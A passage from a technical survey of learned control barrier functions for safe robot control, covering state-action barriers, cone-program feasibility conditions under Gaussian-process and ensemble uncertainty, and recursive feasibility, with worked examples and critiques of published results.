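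The tests of the hybrid used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. The nominal models had errors, such as a 50% error in the kinematics, and a simulated wind changed direction continuously. The hybrid earned the highest reward in the tested tasks with both a simple point robot and a two-wheeled car. However, the learning algorithm allowed 25 violations per 2,000-step episode, so this was not a test of strict safety.

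A second experiment used a physical one-tenth-scale race car that drove back and forth around a hazard in a 4.2 m square arena. Kalaria and colleagues first trained the policy to reach the goal and avoid the walls in a simulator without the hazard, then trained each version on the real car for ten minutes.

| Method | Average trip time (s) | Violating time steps per trip |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.42 | 146.1 |
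| Filter with residual network | 3.42 | 7.33 |
| Filter with observer | 3.47 | 2.60 |
| Filter with both | 3.37 | 2.07 |

The observer alone was much safer than the network alone, and combining them improved safety further, but by less. Each method has one reported ten-minute run, so the difference between 2.60 and 2.07 could be due to chance.

None of the filters eliminated violations. The hybrid's algorithm lists the observer's error bound as an input, but its barrier condition includes the estimated disturbance without subtracting a margin for error in that estimate. The omission matters in wind, which can change even when the robot's state does not. In the simulations, the wind's direction makes five full turns per second, so an estimate 10 ms old can be wrong by about 31% of the wind's strength.

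### Learning the test itself

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces h with a function H(x, u) that evaluates an action directly, so the filter does not have to predict the next state. The filter accepts an action if H(x, u) ≥ 0 (the paper uses the opposite sign). For H to be valid, there must be a set of allowed states in which every state has at least one accepted action and every accepted action keeps the system in the set. By induction, a system that starts in this set and takes only accepted actions then remains safe.

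If a barrier function h is available, one such function is

H(x, u) = min{c(x), h(next state)/(1 − η)},

where c(x) is nonnegative when the state meets the original constraint. Each recorded transition supplies the next state, so a neural network can learn H without a model of the dynamics. The effect of the dynamics on h is now part of H, and model error has become error in H. The network has to learn over all combinations of state and action, which takes more data than learning a function of the state alone.

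He and colleagues describe three ways to learn H, which require different prior knowledge.

- Supervised learning needs a valid barrier function for the unknown system. It calculates H for each recorded transition from the formula above.
- Learning from an expert needs a controller that can bring the system safely from some set of starting states to a known terminal set. Neither the controller's formula nor the set of starting states has to be known.
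- Reinforcement learning needs only transitions and the constraint c. It looks for a solution of H(x, u) = min{c(x), max H(next state, next action)}, with the maximum taken over the next action.

The first two have guarantees if the learning error is at most ε everywhere. In the supervised case, the filter must accept actions down to H = −(2 − η)ε/η, because an error in H might otherwise make it reject every action. To compensate, the engineer designs h for a state constraint that is stricter by 2(1 − η)ε/η. With η = 0.1, these adjustments are 19ε and 18ε. The guarantee does not cover the reinforcement-learning version, whose learning error may be unbounded.

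For the expert version, He and colleagues measured ε = 0.083 on the training samples. Their theorem then requires a tightening of 0.18, and they used 0.2. They cite Hoeffding's inequality to extend the check from the samples to the whole region. But the theorem requires the condition to hold at every state, which Hoeffding's inequality cannot show. It can only bound the proportion of states where the condition fails, and it requires independent samples.

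He et al. tested the method on a simulated vehicle among obstacles, starting from 141 states. They compared it with a filter that used a learned dynamics model and a learned barrier function. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that met every constraint. A potential field is a hand-designed controller that steers the vehicle toward its goal and, in the full version, away from obstacles.

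| Controller | No filter | Filter with learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field without obstacle avoidance | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Potential field with obstacle avoidance | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| DDPG without safety penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| DDPG with safety penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that the model-based filter did worse because errors in its model and its barrier function added up. The two filters also learned safety differently, since the model-based one considered only 20 steps ahead. The best results in this comparison came from the state-action filter trained with reinforcement learning, which is the version without a guarantee.

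Learning H required a million random state-action samples, including states outside the constraints. He et al. acknowledge that collecting such data inevitably violates the constraints. Unlike RL-CBF, the method therefore needs a simulator or a setting that tolerates violations while it learns the filter.

### Learning long-term safety from violations

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the dynamics model and learn the constraint. They assume a reasonably accurate control-affine model of the robot and a signal that measures how far each visited state violates the immediate constraint. They lack a function that identifies which states will lead to violations later.

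A neural network learns this from experience by predicting the discounted sum of future violations under the current policy. A sum of zero means that the policy stays safe from that state onward. The network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the sum, and the learned barrier can be written as

h(s) = τ − μ(s) − mσ(s),

where τ is a tolerance that adjusts to a chosen violation budget. The multiplier m comes from the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Averaging the worst 10% gives m ≈ 1.75, and averaging the worst 90% gives m ≈ 0.20. After tuning, Günster and colleagues used 90% on two of their three tasks, so the margin there was small. It also represents the predicted spread of future violations, not an error bound on the dynamics model.

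D-ATACOM uses the dynamics model to construct directions of movement that keep the constraint satisfied, and the policy chooses among them, instead of projecting an unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action. Because these directions change as h changes, the critic learns from executed actions and the policy update differentiates through the construction, much as in Emam and colleagues' method. A separate memory keeps unsafe transitions so that the network continues to train on them as violations become rarer.

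In a simulated navigation task where a robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm, D-ATACOM was both safer and more successful than the other safe-learning algorithms tested. In simulated air hockey, it was safer but learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward, partly because it avoided risky shots near the edge of the table. The original ATACOM did well on this task when its hand-designed constraint was forward invariant, but otherwise it violated safety about as often as an ordinary learning algorithm.

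Günster and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong dynamics model by adding damping and random disturbances to the air-hockey simulator. Larger disturbances reduced the reward, but the level of violations stayed about the same. The network learns from what happens in the simulator, including violations caused by the wrong model, so it can make the barrier stricter where the model fails. This correction is empirical, with no bound on the remaining error. It also requires the agent to visit unsafe states, so Günster and colleagues consider training directly on real robots difficult and propose training in simulators with varied dynamics first.

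## When a tightened constraint still has a solution

RL-CBF and Emam and colleagues' filter subtract a margin that depends only on the state. A robot with strong enough actuators can make up for this margin with a stronger action. For example, if the margin requires another 10 cm/s of retreat, the robot can reverse 10 cm/s faster. When the effect of the action is itself uncertain, however, the margin grows with the action. A stronger action may then add uncertainty faster than it adds safety, in which case no action satisfies the constraint.

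A robot is sliding towards the wall and has to reverse. If its motor delivers between 70% and 130% of the commanded speed, a command to retreat at 1 m/s produces at least 0.7 m/s, and doubling the command doubles that minimum. But if the agent has so little data that it can only place the percentage between −20% and 220%, the same command might drive the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s, and doubling the command could raise that speed to 0.4 m/s.

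A state is pointwise feasible if at least one action there satisfies the tightened barrier condition. In 2021, Castañeda and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for pointwise feasibility with a Gaussian-process margin.

### A kernel for errors that depend on the action

For control-affine dynamics, the error in the predicted dh/dt has the form a(x) + b(x)u, where a is the error in the drift and b the error in the effect of the action. A transition measures only the sum. Castañeda and colleagues therefore fit one Gaussian process to the sum but build its kernel from separate parts. With a single action, the covariance between the errors at (x, u) and (x′, u′) is

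k₁(x, x′) + k₂(x, x′) u u′.

The kernel k₁ describes how the drift error varies from state to state, and k₂ does the same for the gain error. Further actions add further terms of the second kind. This structure makes the predicted mean affine in u, and it makes the variance quadratic:

σ²(x, u) = C₁₁ + 2C₁₂u + C₂₂u².

C₁₁ is the remaining variance of the drift error at x, C₂₂ that of the gain error, and C₁₂ their covariance.

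The covariance matters because of how agents collect data. Suppose that before any measurement, the robot's drift error at the wall has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s and its gain error has one of 0.4. The robot then passes the same spot many times, always at a commanded 0.5 m/s. The formula now gives the combined error a standard deviation of 0.28 |u − 0.5| m/s. This is zero at the practised speed, 0.14 m/s at a standstill and 0.42 m/s for a retreat at 1 m/s, so the uncertainty is largest for the action the robot would need in an emergency.

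### From a quadratic program to a cone program

Let v be the predicted value of L_f h + α(h), which is the amount by which the barrier condition holds with zero action. Let w be the predicted value of L_g h, the effect of each unit of action. Both include the learned corrections. The tightened condition is

v + wu ≥ β √(C₁₁ + 2C₁₂u + C₂₂u²),

with β from the uniform bound in *Gaussian-process margins and what their probability covers*. The right-hand side is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u. A constraint that keeps such a length below an affine function is a second-order cone constraint, and the filter becomes a second-order cone program. Such programs are convex, so standard solvers find the best action reliably.

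A quadratic program with a single linear constraint always has a solution if w is not zero and the action is unlimited, but one with a single cone constraint may not. Castañeda and colleagues' controller also contains a stability condition, but a slack variable allows that condition to be violated, so only the barrier condition can leave the program without a solution.

In their 2020 work on actuation uncertainty, Taylor and colleagues had already obtained a convex program without a statistical model. Each data point adds linear inequalities that rule out some of the possible models, and the controller must satisfy its condition for all that remain. The same difficulty can arise if doing nothing is unsafe and a positive action helps under some of the remaining models but harms under others, because no single action then satisfies the condition for every model.

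### One action at two levels of uncertainty

A small example shows both outcomes. Let v = −1, w = 1 and β = 2, with a drift variance of 0.25, a gain variance of c and no covariance:

−1 + u ≥ 2 √(0.25 + cu²).

One can think of u as braking effort. Without braking, the condition fails by 1, and each unit of braking should reduce the shortfall by 1. With a perfect model, u = 1 would be enough to satisfy it.

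| Braking u | Predicted surplus, −1 + u | Margin with c = 0.04 | Margin with c = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.60 |
| 2.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.24 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.12 | 12.04 |

With c = 0.04, the effect of each unit of braking has a standard deviation of 0.2. Squaring both sides of the constraint gives 0.84u² ≥ 2u, so the smallest allowed braking is 2/0.84, or about 2.38. The constraint still has a solution, though the uncertainty more than doubles the braking required.

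With c = 0.36, the standard deviation is 0.6 per unit of braking. At high effort, each further unit of braking raises the predicted surplus by 1 but raises the margin by almost 1.2, so the shortfall is larger at u = 10 than at u = 2. No amount of braking satisfies the tightened constraint.

### The necessary condition and λ†

If the program has a solution at a state, then

[v w] C⁻¹ [v w]ᵀ ≥ β²,

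where C is the matrix of the variances and covariances above. The left-hand side is the highest value that (v + wu)²/σ² can approach for any action. If the prediction never gets β standard deviations away from zero, no action can pass.

In the example with c = 0.36, the left-hand side is 1/0.25 + 1/0.36 = 6.78. This exceeds β² = 4, so the necessary condition holds even though no action satisfies the tightened constraint. This happens because squaring removes the sign of the predicted surplus. The squared ratio of predicted surplus to standard deviation peaks at u = −0.69, where the surplus is −1.69 and the standard deviation is 0.65, so the model predicts a violation there with high confidence.

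The sufficient condition compares how fast safety and uncertainty grow with the action. Let C₂₂ now stand for the whole block of C that belongs to the actions, and let λ† be the smallest eigenvalue of

F = β²C₂₂ − wᵀw.

If λ† is negative, the program has a solution. The proof constructs one by moving far enough along the eigenvector of λ†, with the sign chosen so that h increases. In that direction, the predicted benefit grows faster than the margin and eventually exceeds it, whatever the value of v. Castañeda and colleagues point out that a controller can calculate λ† before trying to solve the program.

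With one action, F is the number β²c − w². It equals −0.84 for c = 0.04 and 0.44 for c = 0.36, and changes sign at c = 0.25. Taking square roots shows that λ† is negative when β√c is less than |w|, that is, when the confidence interval for the action's effect on h excludes zero. The data must therefore determine the sign of that effect, but not its size. With several actions, a single direction with a known sign is enough.

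How much data this takes depends on β. At β = 2, the standard deviation of the action's effect can be up to half the effect. At β = 410, a low estimate of the value the uniform bound required in the cruise-control test, it can be at most 0.24% of the effect.

### The three cases of the full theorem

The complete theorem has a geometric reading. Plot the margin as a height above every possible action. The result is a bowl whose sides straighten out into those of a cone. The predicted surplus v + wu is a flat, tilted sheet. An action passes where the sheet is at or above the bowl. The program has a solution if and only if the necessary condition holds and one of these cases applies:

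- **λ† < 0.** In some direction the sheet is steeper than the side of the bowl, so it rises above the bowl eventually. The allowed actions form an unbounded region with a hyperbola as its edge.
- **λ† > 0, and v − wF⁻¹(β²C₂₁ − wᵀv) ≥ 0.** The bowl is steeper than the sheet in every direction, so the sheet can only cut across the bottom. The allowed actions fill an ellipse. The inequality excludes sheets that pass below the bowl and cut its mirror image underneath.
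- **λ† = 0, and v − wC₂₂⁻¹C₂₁ > 0.** In one direction the sheet runs parallel to the side of the bowl. The inequality requires a positive surplus at the action with the least uncertainty, and the allowed region then has a parabola as its edge.

C₂₁ is the column of covariances between the drift error and the gain errors. The expression in the elliptical case is −1 − 1/0.44 = −3.27 for c = 0.36, and the expression in the parabolic case is −1 for c = 0.25. In both cases the theorem correctly implies that no action exists.

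### Limits on the action

The theorem allows actions of any size, but real machines have limits. Suppose the brakes in the example cannot exceed u = 2. With c = 0.04, the surplus at full braking is 1 and the margin is 1.28, so the filter has no acceptable action, even though λ† is still −0.84. Better knowledge of the brakes would hardly help, because even with c = 0 the drift uncertainty alone gives a margin of 1, which full braking only just meets.

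The confidence bound that supplies β holds for a bounded set of actions, but the proof for negative λ† uses an action as large as necessary. The guarantee is complete only if the action constructed in the proof falls within the bounded set.

Mestres and Cortes (2023), in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*, give a condition that does take the size of the action into account. Suppose some action of size at most B satisfies the true barrier condition with a surplus of m. The tightened condition then has a solution, on the event that the confidence bound holds, if the largest singular value of the square root of C is less than

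m / (2β √(1 + B²)).

The factor of 2 arises because the learned mean may be wrong by one full margin and the filter subtracts another. The proof shows that this same action of size B satisfies the tightened constraint, so the result still holds under an actuator limit of B or more. In the example, full braking at u = 2 gives a surplus of 1 if the predicted means are right. The formula then requires standard deviations below 0.11 in both drift and gain, but the assumed values are 0.5 and 0.2. The drawback is that an engineer must know B and m even though the system's dynamics are uncertain.

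### The cruise-control test

Castañeda and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 m/s, following another car travelling at 14 m/s. The barrier function is the gap minus the distance the following car covers in 1.8 seconds, and the action is the force at the wheels. The car's mass is 1,650 kg in the nominal model, but its true mass is 3,300 kg. A controller that relied on the nominal model broke the safety constraint after about 7 seconds.

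The nominal model also halves every coefficient of rolling resistance, so resistance divided by mass is the same in both models and the drift has no error. The error is entirely in the effect of the action, because each newton of braking slows the real car half as much as predicted. A residual that depends only on the state, as in RL-CBF, could not represent this error.

Castañeda and colleagues collected the car's data in episodes. In the first, the nominal controller ran until the car violated the constraint. They trained the Gaussian process on that run and used the cone program to control the next one, which stopped as soon as the program had no solution. They then added the new data and repeated the process until a run was feasible from start to finish, which took seven episodes and 189 data points. In these runs the program always became infeasible before the car became unsafe, which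 the paper attributes to the 95% confidence bound. The final controller kept the car safe and closely matched one that used the true dynamics. Each solve took 7.4 ± 4.2 milliseconds on a laptop.

The test supports the claim that a filter can handle a large error in the action's effect once it has suitable data, but it does not show that an agent can obtain those data safely, because the first data came from a run that broke the constraint. Stopping a run when the program has no solution is also possible only in simulation, since a real car would still need a command while closing on the car in front. The program also placed no limit on the wheel force.

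### Learning the whole dynamics

Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, also arrive at a cone program, but they learn f and g in full rather than only their combined effect on h. They collect f and g in one matrix and model it with a matrix-variate Gaussian process. The covariance is a product of two parts, one relating the state variables to each other and one relating the drift to the effects of the actions. The prediction keeps this product form, so for a system with n state variables, fitting k data points takes time proportional to k³, compared with k³n³ for a more flexible model. The two had similar accuracy in the paper's tests. The learned model can also be reused when there is a new obstacle, because the obstacle changes h but not the dynamics.

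The confidence multiplier here is the standard normal quantile, about 2.33 for 99%. The resulting confidence is pointwise and Bayesian. At 50% the multiplier is zero, and the program reduces to the quadratic program for the mean prediction.

Dhiman and colleagues simulated a vehicle with car-like steering that had to pass two round obstacles. In one comparison, the true wheelbase was 12 but the prior mean was based on a wheelbase of 1, so the model greatly overestimated how sharply the vehicle turned. The vehicle drove into an obstacle with the filter that used only the mean, but slowed down and turned away with the 99% filter. In another comparison, the true wheelbase was 1 and the prior mean was based on a wheelbase of 8. Without learning, the vehicle got stuck between the obstacles because the uncertainty was too large for the condition to hold there. With a learning update every 40 steps,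 it passed through. The paper shows one trajectory for each setting, so these results illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it works.

Dhiman and colleagues take an infeasible program to mean that no action reaches the required probability under the current model. The controller can then ask a person to take over or request more data.

To cover the time between solves, the filter requires a small extra surplus, and a bound on how fast the dynamics can change then determines how long the controller may hold its action. In the vehicle simulation, the theoretical bound was about 100 times a numerical estimate, so the guaranteed holding time was far shorter than necessary. Like a lower v, the extra surplus raises the action required but leaves λ† unchanged.

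### Higher-order barriers

When the action affects h only through its second derivative, as a force affects a distance, the barrier condition contains derivatives of the unknown drift and products of unknown functions. Its value is then no longer normally distributed under Dhiman and colleagues' model. They show that its mean is still affine in the action and its variance still quadratic, so the problem is still a cone program. They use Cantelli's inequality to get a probability bound from the mean and variance alone, whatever the distribution. The multiplier becomes √(p/(1 − p)), which is 9.95 for 99% confidence instead of 2.33, so the action's effect must be known about four times as precisely before λ† turns negative.

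In *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*, Aali and Liu (2024) avoid the products by learning the total error in the higher-order condition as a single number, as Castañeda and colleagues do for the first-order condition. They prove that this error separates from the nominal prediction only if the functions α in the barrier condition are linear. The error is then again affine in the action, and the same kind of kernel yields a cone constraint with the uniform β.

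Aali and Liu's feasibility conditions follow the 2021 ones, except that they require the counterpart of F to be negative definite, which means that all its eigenvalues are negative. This is impossible with two or more actions, because some direction of action then has no predicted effect on h, and only the positive uncertainty term remains in that direction. However, their proof uses just one eigenvector, so one negative eigenvalue is enough, as in the 2021 result.

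Both of their simulations have a single action. In a cruise-control task with a fixed minimum gap of 30 m, the true car weighed four times as much as the nominal one, and the filter needed 119 samples. In an active suspension task, the filter had to keep a car body within 6 cm of its rest position and needed 174 samples. The true masses, spring stiffnesses and damping were all 2.25 times their nominal values. These factors cancel in the passive motion, so again the only error was in the effect of the action. In both tasks, the first data came from running the nominal controller until the system became unsafe. The nominal controller violated the limit both times, and the learned one stayed within it.

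### Several constraints and sudden changes

A robot usually has to meet more than one condition, and two cone constraints can each have solutions without having any in common. Mestres and Cortes study a barrier condition together with a stability condition that has no slack. If the uncertainty satisfies their bound for each condition, calculated with that condition's own surplus, both conditions can hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. A second test does not use B but requires solving an equation in one unknown.

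In the simulation of a system with two state variables, the controller steered around a round obstacle towards a target until its program had no solution. With more data near the target, the controller got closer before this happened. The cause was the stability condition, not the obstacle. Near the target this condition leaves almost no surplus, so even a small model error uses it up. The two tests were good indicators of where the program would have no solution, and the one that uses B took on average a fiftieth of the time needed to solve the program.

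Feasibility also affects how smooth the controller is. The continuous-time theorem on forward invariance assumes that the action does not jump as the state changes, because the equations of motion may otherwise have no unique solution. Mestres and Cortes prove that a smooth safe controller exists if some action strictly satisfies all the constraints. Under the same condition, the smallest allowed action at a given state differs from the one at a nearby state by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. Theorems usually assume the stronger property that one constant works for all pairs of nearby states, which requires a further condition on the active constraints.

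*SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) builds the cone constraint into a neural-network policy, so it needs no separate solver. A correction moves the network's raw output into the allowed region. For a single constraint, the correction has a closed form or requires solving one scalar equation, and its form depends on whether the region is an ellipsoid, a paraboloid or a hyperboloid. Stopping the calculation early makes the correction less accurate but never breaks the constraint. In a test of three-dimensional obstacle avoidance with uncertain inputs, the policy met its constraint at every evaluated input and ran faster than the solvers it was compared with. The method finds an allowed action with little computation, but it assumes that one exists for every input.

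### Feasible now and feasible later

With an exact model, a valid barrier function guarantees a safe action at every safe state, so pointwise feasibility is enough. With a learned margin, it may not be enough. Castañeda and colleagues assume that h is valid for the real system, so a safe action exists. But the filter can only use actions that can be certified from its data, and it may let the system reach a state where there are none. Recursive feasibility is the stronger property that the program has a solution at every state the controlled system later visits.

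The braking example shows how a filter can run into problems. As a car approaches an obstacle, v falls because doing nothing becomes less acceptable. Everything else in the table stays fixed.

| v | Allowed u with c = 0.04 | Allowed u with c = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.93 or more | −0.70 to 9.8 |
| 1 | 0 or more | 0 to 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 or more | 0.73 to 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 or more | none |
| −1 | 2.38 or more | none |

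At v = 2 both filters permit mild acceleration and behave alike. As v falls, the allowed range for c = 0.36 shrinks from both ends, because weak braking is insufficient and strong braking is too uncertain, and it vanishes at v ≈ 0.55. The sign of λ† distinguishes the two filters from the start. It is positive in every row for c = 0.36, so the program is feasible only as long as the drift is harmless. Castañeda and colleagues used this sign in their 2022 paper, where a car checks how uncertain its braking model is while the vehicle in front is still far away, and collects data to keep λ† negative (see *When safety margins block the data that would shrink them*).

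Limits on the action can cause the same problem without any learning. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, study groups of drones with limited acceleration. They construct a case in which the ordinary filter's command leads to a state where two constraints can each be met alone but no longer together. To prevent this, they compute a number whose sign shows whether any allowed acceleration meets all the constraints. The controller predicts this number one step ahead for each of nine candidate commands. Among the candidates whose number reaches a desired value, it picks the one closest to the intended command. If none does, it picks the candidate with the highest number. It then solves the usual quadratic program. In the constructed case this kept the next step feasible, but predicting one step ahead cannot rule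 out infeasibility two steps later.

A barrier function that already accounts for the future prevents the constraint from becoming infeasible. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) obtains one through adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a disturbance opposes the controller. Its value function measures how safe a state is under the best control and the worst disturbance, and a companion function evaluates each action. The filter accepts an action if the action preserves enough of the state's value. Every state in the largest set that can be kept safe has such an action, and taking it keeps the system in the set, so the filter is recursively feasible there. Like He and colleagues' state-action barrier, the test needs no explicit dynamics model once the two functions are available. The proof applies to the exact functions, which a network trained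 by reinforcement learning only approximates.

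## Neural ensembles and Bayesian networks as sources of the margin

A Gaussian process provides its own margin, but it scales poorly to large data sets and many state variables. Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems*, found Gaussian processes too slow beyond about 500 data points when they refitted the model while driving. At 50 transitions per second, that is ten seconds of experience. High dimension is a separate problem because a kernel measures similarity by distance. When a state has dozens of variables, almost every new state is far from all recorded ones, so σ stays close to its prior value. According to *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), early work on learned dynamics used Gaussian processes and local linear models, but complex systems need models with more capacity.

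A neural network can learn from millions of transitions and predicts quickly, but an ordinary network returns only a prediction, with no σ. Researchers therefore have to construct a spread, and the construction doesn't ensure that the spread is as large as the error.

### How networks produce a spread

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, often with different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, training pulls the networks towards similar predictions. Elsewhere, their predictions depend more on the starting weights and tend to differ. For M networks with predictions f₁ to f_M and mean μ, the disagreement is

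σ² = (1/M) Σ (f_m − μ)².

This measures only epistemic uncertainty. With enough data, the networks agree on the average outcome and σ approaches zero, even if the system is noisy. In a probabilistic ensemble, each network therefore also outputs a noise variance s_m². Training minimises

(y − f_m)²/(2s_m²) + ½ ln s_m²,

where y is the observed outcome. The first term penalises a small noise estimate where errors are large, and the second penalises a large one everywhere. The total variance is the average of the s_m² plus the disagreement σ².

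Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It sets a random share of the network's units to zero on each pass, both during training and at prediction time. Repeated predictions for the same state therefore differ, and their spread serves as σ.

A Bayesian last layer treats only the final layer of a network as uncertain. The earlier layers turn the state into a list of features, and the output is a weighted sum of these features. Bayesian linear regression on the weights gives a variance formula like that of a Gaussian process, but the matrix to invert has one row per feature instead of one per data point. However, two states with the same features get the same σ, even if only one of them is near the data.

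### Two ways to apply the spread

One rule subtracts β standard deviations from the mean prediction, as with a Gaussian process. The other requires every member's prediction to satisfy the barrier condition. Suppose the robot is 50 cm from the wall and η = 0.1, so the next gap must be at least 45 cm. Five networks predict the next gap for two possible commands.

| Command | Predicted gaps (cm) | Mean | σ | Mean − σ | Mean − 2σ | Lowest prediction |
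|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46, 46, 46, 46, 50 | 46.8 | 1.6 | 45.2 | 43.6 | 46.0 |
| B | 47, 47, 47, 47, 44.5 | 46.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 44.5 |

With β = 2, the first rule rejects command A, although all five networks predict an acceptable gap. The outlying prediction of 50 cm is on the safe side, but it increases σ as much as an equal deviation towards the wall would. With β = 1, the first rule accepts command B even though one network predicts a violation.

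Among five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the first rule is always at least as strict as the second when β is 2 or more. In an ensemble of 50, one prediction can be seven standard deviations below the mean, so the first rule with β = 2 may accept an action that this prediction rules out.

The rules also lead to different optimisation problems. If h is linear and every member is control-affine, requiring all members to pass adds one linear constraint per member, and the filter remains a quadratic program. The standard deviation depends on the action and gives a cone constraint. (*Choosing safe actions under ReLU dynamics with mixed-integer programming* covers networks that are not control-affine.)

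Requiring all five ensemble members to pass gives only about 83% confidence at a single state, even under the generous assumption that the real robot behaves like a sixth network drawn in the same way as the other five. Under that assumption, the robot's next gap is equally likely to take any rank among the six, so it is the smallest one time in six.

### Treating model error as noise

BALSA was an early controller that used a network's uncertainty in a barrier condition. Fan and colleagues developed it for fast driving on rough ground, with Mars rovers in mind. It follows a path from a separate planner and does not learn a policy, so it belongs to adaptive control rather than reinforcement learning. BALSA learns the residual in the drift and assumes that the effect of the action, g, is known exactly. It cancels the predicted residual and treats σ(x) as the strength of continuous random noise.

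Its barrier condition has no β. It uses a function that grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set and limits how fast that function may grow on average. For the robot at the wall, one can use 1/z and allow growth of 100% per second, which gives

u ≤ z − σ²/z.

The margin σ²/z increases as the gap closes. With σ = 0.1 m/√s, it is 1 cm/s at a gap of 1 m and 1 m/s at a gap of 1 cm.

Fan and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with probability 1, but they assume that no error remains beyond what σ describes. They acknowledge Lew and colleagues' objection that noise does not faithfully represent a fixed model error. The growing margin offers some protection against such an error. If the floor slides the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s and the model omits this motion, the robot in the example still stops about 4 cm short, because at that distance the filter commands a retreat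 at 0.2 m/s. A robot that cannot reverse would hit the wall. BALSA's optimisation includes actuator limits and allows slack on the barrier condition, so the theorem does not apply to steps that use slack.

In a car simulation, controllers without a barrier broke the safety limits, as did a barrier controller with an uncorrected model. A fixed worst-case margin prevented violations but made the car follow its path poorly. BALSA stayed safe and followed the path well. Fan and colleagues then compared three learned models in another simulator, where two neural networks came close to a Gaussian process in accuracy. In the second minute of driving, the average tracking error was 0.097 with the Gaussian process, 0.105 with the dropout network and 0.110 with the network that had a Bayesian last layer, compared with 0.522 without learning.

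On a one-fifth-scale car driving over sand and rocks, learning reduced the average tracking error by 44%. The car also slowed or stopped for an obstacle in its path. The paper reports tracking errors and example runs but no violation counts, so it does not show how reliable the margin was.

### Accuracy near the data and away from them

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, tested how well such methods estimate uncertainty before using them on a robot. They fitted networks to noisy samples of a curve, leaving gaps in the data, and measured calibration error, which compares the share of outcomes that fall within each confidence interval with the share that should. A perfectly calibrated method scores zero.

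| Method | Calibration error near the data | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Direct error estimator | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 |

In an anchored ensemble, training pulls each network towards its own random set of weights, so the networks' predictions differ where there are no data. The ensemble did much better in those regions than near the data, where its members agreed and their spread did not capture the remaining noise. The ensembles in this test did not estimate the noise as an output, so the result does not count against probabilistic ensembles.

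A direct error estimator is a second network trained to predict the first network's squared error. It works well near the data but has no errors to learn from elsewhere. DADEE adds the estimator's output to the disagreement of an anchored ensemble. The estimator may underestimate errors on new data because it learns from errors on the training data, which may be smaller.

Ataei and Dhiman then simulated a wheeled robot that had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls. The robot learned its dynamics as it drove, and its filter used Dhiman and colleagues' cone program. The table shows the percentage of steps with an active barrier constraint that failed, for different required probabilities of safety.

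| Method | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Anchored ensemble | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Direct error estimator | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| DADEE | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A filter that ignored uncertainty failed on 24.2% of these steps. At a required probability of 50%, the confidence multiplier is zero, so none of the methods has a margin, but the anchored ensemble still failed on only 5.8%. Most of its improvement therefore seems to come from averaging several networks, which makes the prediction more accurate. The margin accounts for the further fall to 0.4%. The anchored ensemble alone did better than DADEE at required probabilities of 60% and 70%, so the test provides little evidence that the second network makes the robot safer.

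Ataei and Dhiman's guarantee covers one time step and assumes the real dynamics follow the predicted distribution. They say long-term safety also requires a planner. When no action satisfies the cone constraint, the controller retrains on the same data, and if that fails, it scales down the uncertainty until an action passes. This scaling removes part of the margin where the model may be least reliable, and the guarantee no longer applies.

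### A margin that leaves out disagreement

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adapts RL-CBF to simulated walking and running robots. It keeps the policy, the second network that predicts earlier corrections, and the quadratic program, but replaces the Gaussian process with a probabilistic ensemble. Each member is control-affine and predicts a noise level that depends on the state. Earlier work had found that learning a control-affine model alongside the policy could make training unstable, so CAPSULE trains the ensemble beforehand on a million recorded transitions. The ensemble's prediction loss was similar to that of an ensemble without the control-affine restriction.

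The filter uses the average prediction and subtracts a multiple of the average noise level. The disagreement between ensemble members does not enter the margin, although Narava and colleagues say that the ensemble captures total uncertainty. Suppose each of the five networks predicts noise of 0.2 cm for command B above. With β = 2, CAPSULE's margin would be 0.4 cm, and the command would pass with a predicted gap of 46.1 cm. Including the disagreement would lower the gap to 44.5 cm, and the command would fail.

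The published formula also subtracts the noise from the predicted state before evaluating h. This is conservative only if h increases with every state variable. For a speed limit with h = v_max − v, subtracting the noise lowers the predicted speed and makes the condition easier to satisfy.

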